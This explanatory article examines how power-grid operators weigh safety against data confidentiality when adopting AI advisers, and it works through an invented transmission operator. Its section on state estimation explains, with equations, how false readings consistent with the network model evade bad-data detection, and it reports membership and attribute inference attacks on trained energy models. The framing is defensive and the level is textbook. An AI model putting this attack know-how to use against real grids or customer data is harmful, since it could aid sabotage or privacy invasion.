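# Safety and data confidentiality in AI for controlling critical infrastructure

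## How infrastructure is controlled, and what safety and confidentiality mean there

Critical infrastructure is the equipment that a society cannot easily do without, such as power grids, waterworks, railways and pipelines. Computers run most of it. Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) used in offices. Operators have used machine learning in OT for years, mostly for forecasting and maintenance. They are now trying out artificial intelligence that advises control-room staff and occasionally controls the equipment directly.

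AI that controls critical infrastructure uses data that would also help someone who wanted to cause a blackout, so keeping the data secret can make the system safer. But secrecy can also make the system less safe if it keeps the data from the model, the operator who checks the model's advice or the engineer who investigates an accident. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how a control system works.

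### From a reading to a command

Suppose a regional transmission operator runs high-voltage lines that serve about three million people. (The operator and all figures about it are invented.) One of its substations has a nominal voltage of 230 kilovolts (kV), and staff try to keep the actual voltage within 5 per cent of that, between 218.5 and 241.5 kV. Voltage above this range strains insulation, while voltage below it makes some equipment draw more current, which lowers the voltage further and, in a bad case, causes part of the grid to collapse.

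On a hot afternoon, the voltage at a substation sags to 221 kV. An instrument transformer there scales the voltage down to a level that electronics can handle. A remote terminal unit, a small rugged computer at the substation, converts the signal into a number and sends it to the control centre. The supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system at the centre collects this number and some 6,000 other measurements every four seconds and displays the voltage on a screen.

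A single measurement can be wrong, so the control centre also runs state estimation, which calculates the most likely condition of the whole grid from the measurements and a model of the network. The 221 reading may come from a faulty sensor if the neighbouring substations all show healthy voltages, but it is probably real if their voltages are sagging too. Other software then calculates what would happen if a line or generator failed next. North American reliability standards require operators to run such studies as part of an assessment every 30 minutes, according to a report on control-room tools by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre.

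The operator on shift decides to connect a capacitor bank, a device that raises voltage. The command travels back through the SCADA system to the remote terminal unit, which closes a switch. Four seconds later the screen shows 226 kV.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three ways of running a process. In open-loop control, the output follows fixed settings, as when a timer connects a capacitor bank every weekday at noon. In closed-loop control, the result feeds back into the decision, as when a local controller connects the bank whenever voltage drops below a threshold. In manual mode, people do everything. A power grid uses all three, and it matters a great deal which one an AI system joins.

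Engineers usually describe the equipment along this path with the Purdue model, which arranges it in levels from the physical process up to the head office. The table follows the version in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

| Level | Equipment | In the voltage example | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Instrument transformer, capacitor switch | Source of data for training models |
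| 1: local controllers | Remote terminal units, programmable controllers | Remote terminal unit | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, operators' screens | Display of the reading, dispatch of the command | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Data archives, operations support | Stored readings, study tools | Maintenance predictions, advice to operators |
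| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Office systems | Budgets, long-term planning | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of exported OT data |

The model was developed for factories, and a grid control room fits it only loosely because it spans levels 2 and 3. The model is still useful for seeing how far removed a piece of software is from operating a switch.

CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote it for owners and operators of critical infrastructure who are adding machine learning, large language models or AI agents to OT, and they note that it may also suit older statistical models and rule-based automation. The agencies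 state that following the guidance is voluntary, so its influence comes from the agencies that signed it. BP and several companies that sell network or security products contributed to the text.

### Safety and the three properties of information

Safety means freedom from unacceptable physical harm to people, property or essential supply caused by how the system behaves. CISA and its partners define it slightly more narrowly, leaving out essential supply. The wider definition fits a grid better because the most likely serious harm is a blackout, which hurts people by shutting down hospitals, pumps and traffic signals.

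Confidentiality, integrity and availability are properties of information and of the systems that handle it. Confidentiality means keeping information from people and systems not authorised to have it, so that an outsider who taps the line cannot learn that the substation's voltage is 221 kV. Integrity means that information and commands are correct and that nobody has altered them without authority, so that a reading of 221 kV arrives unchanged and a "connect" command does not arrive as "disconnect". Availability means that people and machines can use information and functions when they need them, so an accurate reading that arrives ten minutes late is a failure of availability.

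Safety can fail even when a reading stays confidential and arrives correct and on time, because the operator can still throw the wrong switch. A thief may also steal a reading without causing any physical effect.

### Why OT ranks them differently

Office computing tends to put confidentiality first because the information is usually what is valuable, and a leak is harder to undo than an outage. If a law firm finds an intruder on a server, it can shut the server down, lose a morning's work and start again, but it cannot take back client files that the intruder has already copied.

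According to NIST, OT systems usually put safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality. Availability matters because many industrial processes run continuously, and even a moment's downtime can be unacceptable. Operators must plan outages days or weeks ahead, and restarting a machine, a common fix in an office, may halt the process. Integrity matters because an intruder who changes an alarm threshold can damage equipment, and false information on a screen can lead a competent operator to take the wrong action.

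Security measures can themselves make operation less safe. Locking an account after a few wrong passwords is sensible in an accounts department but dangerous in a control room during a storm, when the person mistyping the password is the one who has to act. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." The age of the equipment also limits what can be secured. NIST puts the typical life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, against three to five for office machines, and many older devices have no encryption and no spare computing power to add it.

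This ranking is a default for whole systems and can mislead when applied to a particular function. Confidentiality still matters even though it ranks third, because an attacker who wants to disrupt a grid's integrity generally has to learn something about the grid first.

### What AI does there now

The evidence that AI is in use is strongest for forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in use at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load. One forecasts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other forecasts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Each looks two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. The main forecast averages seven machine-learning models, and a separate neural network covers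 some extreme weather. A bad forecast can mislead an operator, but a person or another program still has to act on it before anything physical changes.

Another use is fault detection. ITWeb's *Why ROI in the age of electricity relies on three Rs* reports that Tata Power, an Indian utility, uses machine learning to warn engineers weeks or months before equipment fails. The article favours the technology, so its claims deserve some discount. ERCOT was still developing a detector for a different sort of fault, odd prices in its real-time market. Most of these prices traced back to wrong input data, which is an integrity failure even when no attacker is involved. Under the existing rule-based checks, some could go unnoticed for more than six months.

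AI that advises operators is mostly at the trial stage. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid operation in 2022, and its brochure lists data overload and operators' growing mental load among the problems that AI might ease. Results so far are modest. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes AI projects at PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. After a 2022 storm left 16 transmission lines or other elements out of service at once, PJM's researchers devised a method, partly based on machine learning, for choosing which customers to disconnect to keep the rest of the grid running. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded that an operator would have to verify each plan before issuing it. Another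 project, a forecast of power exchanged with neighbouring grids, performed well but was dropped because PJM had nobody to maintain it.

The 2026 evidence is fresher and points the same way:

- Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing AI support for operators in the laboratory's own operations centre, as AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports. No live grid depends on it.
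- Air Space Intelligence (2026), a software company, announced a collaboration with the US utility National Grid on decision support for planning and operations. A state programme that favours demonstration projects is helping to pay for it, and the first tasks are siting new equipment, planning for extreme weather and mapping outages.
- The US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time under its Genesis Mission, a national AI research programme, according to Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

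ERCOT's list of possible future applications includes language models that would suggest actions in an emergency and machine learning that would speed up optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's physical limits. ERCOT calls its assessments of such applications preliminary.

Much current funding goes to planning, which is further from direct control of equipment. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for connecting new customers and generators to the grid. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads a three-year, $14.2 million project to build a general-purpose model of the US grid. ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* lists National Grid and New York's grid operator among the partners. People have time to catch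 errors in a planning study, but confidentiality is already a concern because utilities in the project supply real operational data.

Direct control is the rarest use. CISA and its partners note that some modern level 1 controllers already run small models that help balance load or hold a safe state. A more ambitious project is a partnership between Microsoft and the Department of Energy that applies AI to automating reactor control at national laboratories (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*). This is research at government sites, and it does not show that any commercial power station has given an AI control. Public evidence probably understates how much AI is in service, since operators with AI in a control loop have security reasons not to disclose it. A New York audit of utilities' use of AI cited risk in a "growing dependency",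 according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

### The voltage adviser

The invented transmission operator is considering moving from AI forecasts to AI advice. A vendor offers an adviser that would use the latest state estimate to recommend voltage settings every five minutes: positions for 60 adjustable transformers, switching for 40 capacitor banks and voltage targets for 25 generators. The person on shift would see each recommendation with the voltages it should produce, then accept or reject it. The existing automatic controllers in the substations would keep running underneath and serve as the fallback if the adviser stopped working or staff stopped trusting it. The vendor promises 2 per cent lower energy losses and fewer excursions outside the voltage band.

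The adviser would produce 288 recommendations a day, or one every five minutes. This is formally manual control with better information, but it becomes closed-loop control if the operator comes to accept the recommendations without looking at them. The required 30-minute assessment would not catch every error, because the adviser would make six recommendations in that time, so the operator would need a faster check.

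Management has not settled where the software would run, which data the vendor would receive, or whether the adviser should ever act on its own. The vendor wants three years of past readings and a full network model, and would prefer to host everything on its own servers. The adviser would also need data held by two neighbouring utilities to account for conditions across the boundary.

### How secrecy bears on safety

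Some secrecy protects the grid. The adviser's network model would show which capacitor banks keep the voltage up when a particular line is out of service, and someone planning an attack could use it as a list of targets. CISA and its partners single out network diagrams and similar engineering records as having lasting value to adversaries. Walter and colleagues write that exposing some of PJM's confidential data could endanger the grid, so PJM rules out vendors who cannot show that they can protect it. Such secrecy delays attackers and makes their work harder, but it does not repair a weak switch, and NIST warns organisations against relying on obscurity for their security.

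Other secrecy does harm because it leaves a model without data it needs. Suppose a neighbouring utility takes a line out for repair and treats its maintenance schedule as confidential. The adviser still calculates as though the line were in service, so it overestimates the available voltage support and recommends disconnecting a capacitor bank. The operator agrees, and the voltage falls out of the permitted band. PJM had a milder form of this problem when it tried to detect anomalies in electricity demand. It could see that something odd was happening as a storm crossed the area, but local utilities held the customer-level records that would have helped to explain it. The data was missing because of an ordinary division of labour between companies rather than secrecy, but the effect on a model is much the same. PJM dropped the project chiefly because nobody could tell from the alerts what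 to do.

Keeping some information secret makes no difference to safety. If the price an operator pays for its AI adviser leaks, the vendor's other customers may ask for a discount, but the leak does not affect the voltage at the substation. The operator may have good commercial reasons to keep the price secret, but doing so is not a safety measure.

Data can need different protection once an AI starts to use them. ERCOT observes that a new machine-learning application may use data that nobody had considered sensitive, and that the security and redundancy around those data may then need revision. A public weather forecast, for example, does not need to be kept confidential. But if the AI adviser uses it to set voltages, a forged or missing forecast can affect the grid, so the operator has to protect the forecast's integrity and availability.

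## Sorting the data by what a leak would allow

The vendor of the voltage adviser has asked for three years of readings and a full network model. Before the transmission operator decides, it needs to know what somebody could do with each item after a leak. The existing labels on its files are little help, because a label such as "confidential" mostly reflects how cautious someone felt when saving the document. The operator may have used the same label for a wiring diagram and a canteen contract.

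### Listing what goes in and out

Staff first list every data flow into and out of the AI. For each flow, they write down who could misuse the data, what that person could do with it, and how long it stays sensitive.

The adviser's inputs are fairly easy to list because the vendor has to ask for them. They are the state estimate, the network model, the archive of past readings, forecasts of weather and demand, generators' limits and costs, and data from the two neighbouring utilities. Outputs are easier to miss. Besides the recommendations and predicted voltages sent to the control room, the adviser produces a log of what the operator accepted, error reports for the vendor's support desk, and backups of all this. The trained model belongs on the list too, since the vendor may keep a copy.

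CISA and its partners advise owners to find out where their training data are stored, who can view or change them, and how vendors access them, particularly from abroad or through a cloud service. They also warn that a company based in another country may have to obey its government's orders even against its customers' interests. Owners may therefore need to count a foreign government among those who could misuse the data, even if the vendor is honest.

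The list of people who might want the data needs more specific entries than "attackers". A burglar wants to know when a house is empty but has no use for a transformer's rating. An electricity trader would pay to know that a rival's generator is about to shut down. A saboteur wants to know which few pieces of equipment would do the most damage if lost. Once staff have named these people, they usually find that each item interests only one or two of them, if any.

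Some data also stay sensitive much longer than others. A reading of 221 kV from Tuesday afternoon is of little use to a saboteur by Wednesday, but the electrical properties of a transmission line may hardly change in forty years.

### Five kinds of data

Engineering configuration data are the lasting descriptions of the system: network diagrams, asset lists, control logic and the order in which staff operate equipment. They include much of what a saboteur needs to plan an attack. A network model is mostly data of this kind, since the lines stay in place for decades, but its list of which switches are open may be out of date within hours.

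Process measurements are continuous readings such as voltage, power flow and temperature. A single reading reveals little, but a long series can show when a factory runs its night shift or how a substation behaves under strain. CISA and its partners recommend protecting these patterns of activity and the intellectual property that measurements can expose.

Customer consumption data are measurements too, but the likely victim of a leak is a household. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) describes how software can work out from a home's total consumption which appliances are running and, from that, how the occupants behave. This requires no sensors on individual appliances, because an oven and a washing machine each draw power in a recognisable pattern. The voltage adviser needs only the total demand at each substation,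 so the operator can avoid the privacy problem by never giving it household records.

Commercial data include generators' costs, their offers to sell power and contract terms. A leak mainly helps competitors. According to Mondaq (2026), a power company that passes proprietary operating data to an AI vendor may also weaken its claim to trade-secret protection, unless the contract restricts how the vendor uses the data and requires the vendor to keep them separate from other customers' data.

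The trained model and its logs are the fifth kind of data. They derive from the other four kinds and can be as sensitive as the most sensitive data that went into them.

### Why a network model is worth protecting

Besides serving as a list of targets, a network model has a less obvious use to an attacker, which comes from the mathematics of state estimation. In the simplified version that engineers use for quick calculations, the readings and the condition of the grid are related by

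z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings and e is the list of their errors. The unknown x describes the condition of the grid, which in this version is the timing of the alternating voltage at each substation relative to the others. These timing differences determine how power flows between substations. H is a table of numbers that engineers derive from the network model. Multiplying H by any x gives the readings that perfect meters would show in that condition.

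There are more meters than unknowns, so the readings check one another. The software looks for the condition that fits them best, giving accurate meters more weight. With W as the table of weights, the answer is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

It then compares the actual readings with those this estimate implies. The difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If the residual's overall size, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold, the software reports that at least one reading is bad. Engineers set the threshold so that ordinary meter noise seldom causes a false alarm.

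An example with invented numbers shows what this test can and cannot catch. Two meters, one at each end of a short line, measure the same flow of power and read 100 and 104 megawatts. The best estimate is 102, and each reading differs from it by 2. If the second meter fails and reads 124, the estimate becomes 112 and both readings differ from it by 12, which sets off the alarm. But if both meters read 20 too high, at 120 and 124, the estimate becomes 122 and each reading again differs from it by 2, so the alarm does not go off even though the estimate is 20 megawatts too high.

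Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same weakness exists in the general case. Let a be a list of errors added to the readings, and suppose that a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The estimate then shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the old residual, so the test gives the same result as before, however large c is. Errors consistent with H look exactly like a real change in the grid's state. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) gives the same condition for an error that no analysis of residuals can detect.

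This is why the network model matters. Random faults almost never line up with H, and an attacker would struggle to make false readings agree with one another across a whole grid without knowing H.

A blackout would still be difficult to cause. In a longer article under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that an attacker would need the current configuration, which changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages and is normally available only in control centres. The attacker would also have to alter readings from meters that are often behind locked doors. Their analysis uses the simplified equation, which becomes less accurate on large grids, and they tested the attacks only in simulations. They add that an experienced operator might notice something was wrong.

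Keeping H secret is therefore only one of several defences, and a limited one, because every engineer who runs a study needs the model. An operator can authenticate readings so that the control centre rejects any altered in transit. It can also give extra physical protection to selected meters whose readings would expose a false picture of the grid. In a moving-target defence, the operator changes some of the grid's electrical properties from time to time, so that a stolen copy of H goes out of date. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) survey detection, moving-target defence and authentication built into hardware in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, written for the IEEE, a professional body for engineers.

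The adviser somewhat increases the harm a false state estimate could do, because it takes the estimate as its input. If the estimate is false, the recommendation will be based on false voltages, and the operator who checks it will see the same false voltages on screen. The automatic controllers in the substations measure voltage locally, so they would still respond to the real voltage unless someone had tampered with them too.

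### What a trained model keeps

Most process measurements lose their sensitivity quickly, but training a model on them can prolong it. CISA and its partners note that measurements used to train or update a model may stay in it, in statistical form, for longer than they would otherwise have existed.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the training data. Ideally the model learns general patterns, such as demand rising on hot afternoons, but it can also fit the quirks of particular records and make unusually small errors on them. An outsider who can query the model may be able to use those small errors to work out whether a record was in the training data (membership inference) or to recover hidden information about the record (attribute inference).

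Taleb, Laurent and Gazeau (2026), in *Uncovering Memorization in Time-Series Imputation Models*, tested both on models that fill gaps in electricity records. Two of the three work at EDF, the French utility. They used half-hourly readings from London homes and energy data from large buildings. For the membership test, they hid one day of a record and had both the model and a reference model that had never seen the private records fill it in. When the first model did much better, they guessed that the record had been in its training data.

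They scored the guesses by the probability of ranking a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so random guessing would score 0.5. Attacks on models trained from scratch on the private data scored between 0.65 and 0.77. Scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 when the developer had fine-tuned a publicly trained model on private records and the attacker had access to the starting version. A vendor that adapts a public forecasting model to each customer would face this higher risk. A simpler attack that used only the size of the model's errors did little better than chance, so a developer who tests for leakage that way could easily miss it.

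The results for attribute inference are more worrying. The researchers hid half a day of a household's consumption and looked for peaks in the model's reconstruction. Models trained on those households recovered 87 to 92 per cent of the real peaks, against 48 to 57 per cent for otherwise identical models trained on other households. About a fifth to a quarter of the reconstructed peaks were false. The test included only households whose membership in the training data the researchers had already detected, so models probably leak less about an average household.

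Forecasting models can also reveal whose data they were trained on. In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) attacked two kinds of model that predict electricity demand for Portuguese customers. (The paper calls them households, but the customers it selected used far more electricity than a home does.) The most successful attack identified 73 per cent of the customers in the training data with no false positives, but the attacker had built practice models on data that included the targets' own records. Without those records, the best result fell to about 13 per cent. Both figures are imprecise because each model was trained on only 20 customers and the results varied a lot from run to run.

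Their comparison of single records with whole customers matters more for the grid. Even the strongest attack picked out fewer than 7 per cent of individual training records at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. The figure for customers could reach 73 per cent because evidence from thousands of records of the same customer adds up. Leakage fell as the number of customers in the training data grew, and single records became easier to detect when the model forecast further ahead.

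Neither team tested a transmission operator's model, so applying their findings to the voltage adviser takes some guesswork. Membership inference would hardly matter there, since anyone can guess that the adviser was trained on its own operator's substations. Attribute inference could matter if it exposed, say, the hours at which a defence plant draws power. The adviser would learn from a small number of substations with very long records, and in the Portuguese data small groups leaked most. However, an attacker would first need a way to query a model that runs in or near a control room.

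An operator that wants its vendor to measure leakage should specify the measure. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) recommends counting how many training records an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging very few other records. An average score can look harmless even when an attacker can be almost certain that a few people's records were in the training data. The paper links this measure to EU data-protection law, under which it matters whether someone is reasonably likely to be able to single out a person. Vendors can reduce leakage, for example by adding noise during training, but this usually makes the model less accurate.

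### Harmless items in combination

Sorting data item by item can also miss harmless items that become sensitive when combined. Suppose a public map shows where the operator's lines run, a contractor's notice lists one of them as out of service next Tuesday, and a supplier's brochure identifies a substation that recently bought a large capacitor bank. Together, these suggest where and when the grid will be short of voltage support.

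Published results can also reveal the private data used to calculate them. Dvorkin (2024), in *Formal Privacy Guarantees for Optimization Datasets in Power Systems*, gives electricity prices as an example. A market operator calculates prices from generators' confidential offers and the limits of the network, and researchers have shown that they can infer the offers from the prices. Dvorkin illustrates this with work on a model of New York's grid with 1,814 connection points.

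The adviser's log calls for the same caution. Every five minutes it records the condition of the grid, the recommended settings and the voltages those settings should produce. Each of the roughly 105,000 entries a year shows how the grid is expected to respond to a change. Someone who studied the log could learn a good deal about the network model without seeing it. Emailing the log to the vendor's help desk would therefore undermine the protection of keeping the model in a locked system.

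AI projects make such combinations more likely by putting data from separate sources, such as sixty substations, a planning department and two neighbouring companies, into one training set. CISA and its partners warn that centralised operating data can help an attacker design a more targeted attack on the equipment. So after staff classify the parts of a training set, they need to classify the whole, and reclassify it whenever somebody adds a source.

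### What the law protects

Several legal classes cut across these kinds of data. In the United States the main one is critical energy infrastructure information, which, together with the closely related critical electric infrastructure information, goes by the abbreviation CEII. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, set up the present procedures in the Federal Register (2016). Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), energy infrastructure information qualifies if it is specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that meets four conditions:

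- it relates details about producing, transporting or distributing energy;
- it could be useful to a person planning an attack;
- it is exempt from mandatory release under the Freedom of Information Act;
- it does more than give the general location of the infrastructure.

The operator's network model fits this description well, but a list of substation addresses does not. The Department of Energy's own rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), excludes facilities for the local distribution of electricity, such as the wires on a residential street.

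A company cannot make information CEII just by labeling it that way. FERC's procedures apply to information that FERC produces or receives, and FERC's CEII Coordinator decides whether a particular item qualifies, according to eCFR's *Delegations to the Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) Coordinator*. Under the Federal Power Act, a designation as critical electric infrastructure information lapses after five years unless the government renews it.

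Information inside the company falls under different rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, and FERC approves them. One of these standards protects "BES Cyber System Information", where BES stands for bulk electric system. It is meant to prevent people from gaining unauthorised access to information about the computer systems that run the grid and using it to compromise them, according to the draft of a new version in NERC's *Cyber Security — Information Protection* (2024). NERC's glossary addresses the combination problem by excluding individual pieces of information that pose no threat by themselves, such as the name of a device, but giving a collection of network addresses as an example of what companies must protect.

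These standards are changing. In March 2026, FERC approved eleven cybersecurity standards and eighteen revised definitions that make it easier for utilities to run several systems as software on shared hardware (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026). The order took effect on 26 May (FERC, 2026), but the new standards apply only from 2028. An operator that buys an adviser today will have to meet the old standards first and the new ones later in the same contract.

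European law treats household data more strictly. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), meter readings that can be linked to a person are personal data. The GDPR can also apply to US companies. Mondaq warns that this could affect power generators with international operations, particularly if they move smart-meter data between countries for an AI system to process. A 2023 EU regulation (2023/1162) sets out how customers can access their meter data and share them with other companies. A 2024 network code (2024/1366) covers the cybersecurity of electricity flows between countries. Authorities use it to classify companies by how much a cyberattack on them could harm those flows, and it includes confidentiality rules for the security information that companies and authorities exchange.

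Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, tells network companies in its data guidance to presume that a dataset is open, then look for reasons to withhold it, such as privacy, security or commercial harm. If they find one, they are supposed to consider releasing a version with some details removed or with figures averaged over a larger area. A company that withholds data has to say what harm it expects, which most confidentiality labels don't require.

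Nuclear technology is also subject to export controls. Under the Part 810 rules, US companies need authorisation from the Department of Energy to share certain nuclear technology with foreigners, sometimes including foreign employees working in the United States. A voltage adviser would rarely use such data, even with a nuclear station on the grid, because it needs the station's electrical limits, not its reactor design. A company that trains AI to control a reactor would have to check its engineers' nationalities as well as the location of its servers.

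None of these classes was designed with trained models in mind. The US definitions depend on what information reveals, regardless of its form, so a model that reproduced protected engineering details could plausibly fall under them, and a cautious operator would assume that it does.

### When everything is secret

Harmless items can reveal sensitive information when combined, so a nervous manager may restrict everything. Over-classification is tempting because it lowers the manager's risk of being blamed for a leak, while the problems it causes affect other people and take time to appear.

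Secrecy can make research harder. Dvorkin writes that most power-system data are classified and that companies in the electricity market act on a small part of the information. Describing the equipment in a standard test grid with 118 connection points takes 1,079 rows of data, and each generator owns two of them. Researchers outside the industry often have to work with invented grids, one of which comes with the warning that its data bear "no relation to the actual grid". The concerns about network models described above justify part of this secrecy, but a method for setting voltages that has run only on invented grids has less evidence to support its use in a control room.

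Over-classification might begin at the invented transmission company when the security team puts its highest label on the adviser project's whole folder because the folder contains the network model. The label then also covers the weather forecast, the addresses of substations visible from the road, and the note explaining why the adviser sometimes recommends disconnecting a capacitor bank. Night-shift operators don't have clearance for the folder, so they judge recommendations without the note. An engineer who needs to give the addresses to a maintenance contractor emails them from a private account. After a few months, staff have learned that the highest label is usually on data that isn't sensitive, and someone handles the network model just as carelessly.

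The remedy is for staff to label each file separately, write down the harm they expect from a leak, and set a date when the label expires unless someone can still name that harm.

### Sorting the adviser's data

One reasonable way for the operator to sort its data is the following.

| Data | What a leak would allow | How long it stays sensitive | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network model: layout, equipment properties, control logic | Finding weak points; making false readings consistent | Decades, until rebuilding changes it | Tightest restriction |
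| Current switch positions and maintenance schedule | Choosing the moment when the grid is weakest; updating an old network model | Hours to weeks | Restricted, but open to control rooms that depend on it |
| Live voltages and flows | Watching how the grid responds to an attack | Minutes to hours | Restricted while live |
| Three-year archive of readings | Learning customers' working patterns and the grid's behaviour under strain | Years | Restricted |
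| Household meter readings | Learning when people are at home and what they use | Years | Keep out of the project; use substation totals |
| Generators' costs and offers | Bidding against them with inside knowledge | Months, longer for costs that change slowly | Commercial confidence |
| Trained model | Recovering parts of the archive; learning how the grid responds | As long as the most lasting data behind it | Same as the network model |
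| Log of recommendations | Reconstructing parts of the network model | As long as the network model | Same as the network model |
| Explanatory notes for operators | Very little, if they leave out equipment details | Not sensitive | Open to all control-room staff |
| Weather forecast, substation addresses | Nothing that is not already public | Not sensitive | Public; protect the forecast against forgery |

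The maintenance schedule is hard to sort because a saboteur would value it but the neighbouring control room needs it. It makes sense to restrict the schedule to a named group that includes that control room.

Given this sorting, the operator should also ask the vendor for more than a promise to delete the three-year archive when the contract ends. The trained model and the log can preserve much of what was sensitive in the archive and the network model, and the vendor might reuse the trained model for its next customer. CISA and its partners recommend an explicit policy on how vendors may use operating data, including where they store the data, how they transmit it and whether they encrypt it. For the adviser, that policy also has to cover the trained model and every copy of the log.

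## Deciding which comes first, function by function

The vendor of the voltage adviser offers two versions. One runs on a computer in the transmission operator's own control centre. The other runs on the vendor's servers, which can hold a larger AI model, and makes fewer mistakes. To use the hosted version, the operator would have to send out its network model, which it has just put under its tightest restriction. Staff know from sorting the data what a leak would allow, but not how much safety to give up to prevent one.

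Conflicts between safety and confidentiality could be settled with a fixed order of priorities, a weighted score, or a safety limit that every option must meet before anyone compares how much data each one discloses.

### A fixed order

Under a fixed order, staff compare options on the first property in a list and consider the next only to break a tie. According to NIST, the usual order for OT is safety, availability, integrity, then confidentiality.

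The main advantage of a fixed order is speed. An operator in an emergency can apply it without estimating anything, and nobody can use elaborate calculations to talk the operator out of it. IEC 62443, the main international series of security standards for industrial control systems, contains a similar rule that security measures should not interfere with essential functions, meaning those that protect health, safety and the environment and keep the equipment available.

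Under a strict fixed order, a lower property matters only when the options tie on every higher one, and exact ties almost never happen. The hosted adviser makes fewer mistakes, so an operator who ranks safety first must choose it even if the vendor is certain to leak the network model. Anyone who wants data can also get them by claiming a small safety benefit.

The order can also be wrong for a particular function. If the adviser's recommendation doesn't arrive, the automatic controllers in the substations carry on as before, but a wrong recommendation may lead the operator to disconnect a capacitor bank that the grid needs. Integrity therefore matters more than availability for the adviser, which reverses NIST's order. NIST would probably accept this, since it tells organisations to adapt its guidance to each site.

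### A weighted score

In weighted scoring, staff score each option on each property, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. Unlike a fixed order of priorities, this lets a large loss of confidentiality outweigh a small gain in safety. It also leaves a record, so a critic can see which weight to dispute.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. In the method's first stage, staff list events that would be disastrous for the organisation, then score each on weighted criteria such as how many people would lose supply, for how long, and whether anyone would be hurt. They use the scores to decide which events get attention first.

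Weights cause more trouble when staff use them to trade safety against confidentiality. In an invented example, staff give the on-site adviser 6 out of 10 for safety and 9 for confidentiality, and the hosted one 8 and 4. With weights of 0.70 for safety and 0.30 for confidentiality, the on-site version wins by 6.9 to 6.8. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the hosted version wins by 7.0 to 6.75. Few managers could explain why safety deserves 0.75 rather than 0.70, and a manager who already has a favourite can pick the weight that makes it win.

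A good score on one property can also make up for a terrible score on another. With enough weight on confidentiality, an adviser that shares nothing and has a safety record no engineer would accept can outscore a much safer one.

### A safety limit

The remaining method is to set a maximum acceptable risk of physical harm, reject every option above it, and choose whichever of the rest discloses the least confidential data. Grid engineers already think this way when they look for the cheapest generator settings, because they reject any that would overload a line, however much money those settings would save.

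Like a fixed order of priority, a safety threshold prevents people's safety from being traded away, but it also allows confidentiality to affect the decision. Once an option is safe enough, a tiny further improvement in safety no longer justifies handing over the network model.

The weakness of this approach is that whoever sets the limit in effect makes the decision, perhaps without realising it. Suppose the on-site adviser would miss 0.2 dangerous voltage excursions a year and the hosted one 0.1. With a limit of 0.25, both pass and the operator keeps its data on site. With a limit of 0.15, only the hosted version passes. With a limit of 0.05, neither passes, and the operator has to add other protection or do without the adviser.

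A safety limit is still the best of these methods for decisions people have time to plan. To set one, they have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which engineers and regulators have some practice with, instead of how many points to give confidentiality. A weighted score can then help them choose among the options that meet the limit. The fixed order is best kept for emergencies, when nobody has time to calculate.

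### When a leak causes physical harm

A security officer might object that a leak can itself be a safety problem. In December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. US officials who investigated thought the intruders had probably obtained genuine login details beforehand. If so, the blackout began with a failure of confidentiality, the property that OT engineers usually rank last.

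The objection is right about leaks of this kind, but it doesn't justify ranking confidentiality higher for every function. The order should depend on the consequences of a failure, regardless of how the failure is labeled. Protecting a password is a safety measure if a leak would let a stranger open circuit breakers, but protecting the adviser's price is not, however the contract labels it. NIST's list of possible consequences of an OT incident includes both injury and the loss of confidential information, and NIST notes that the items are not independent.

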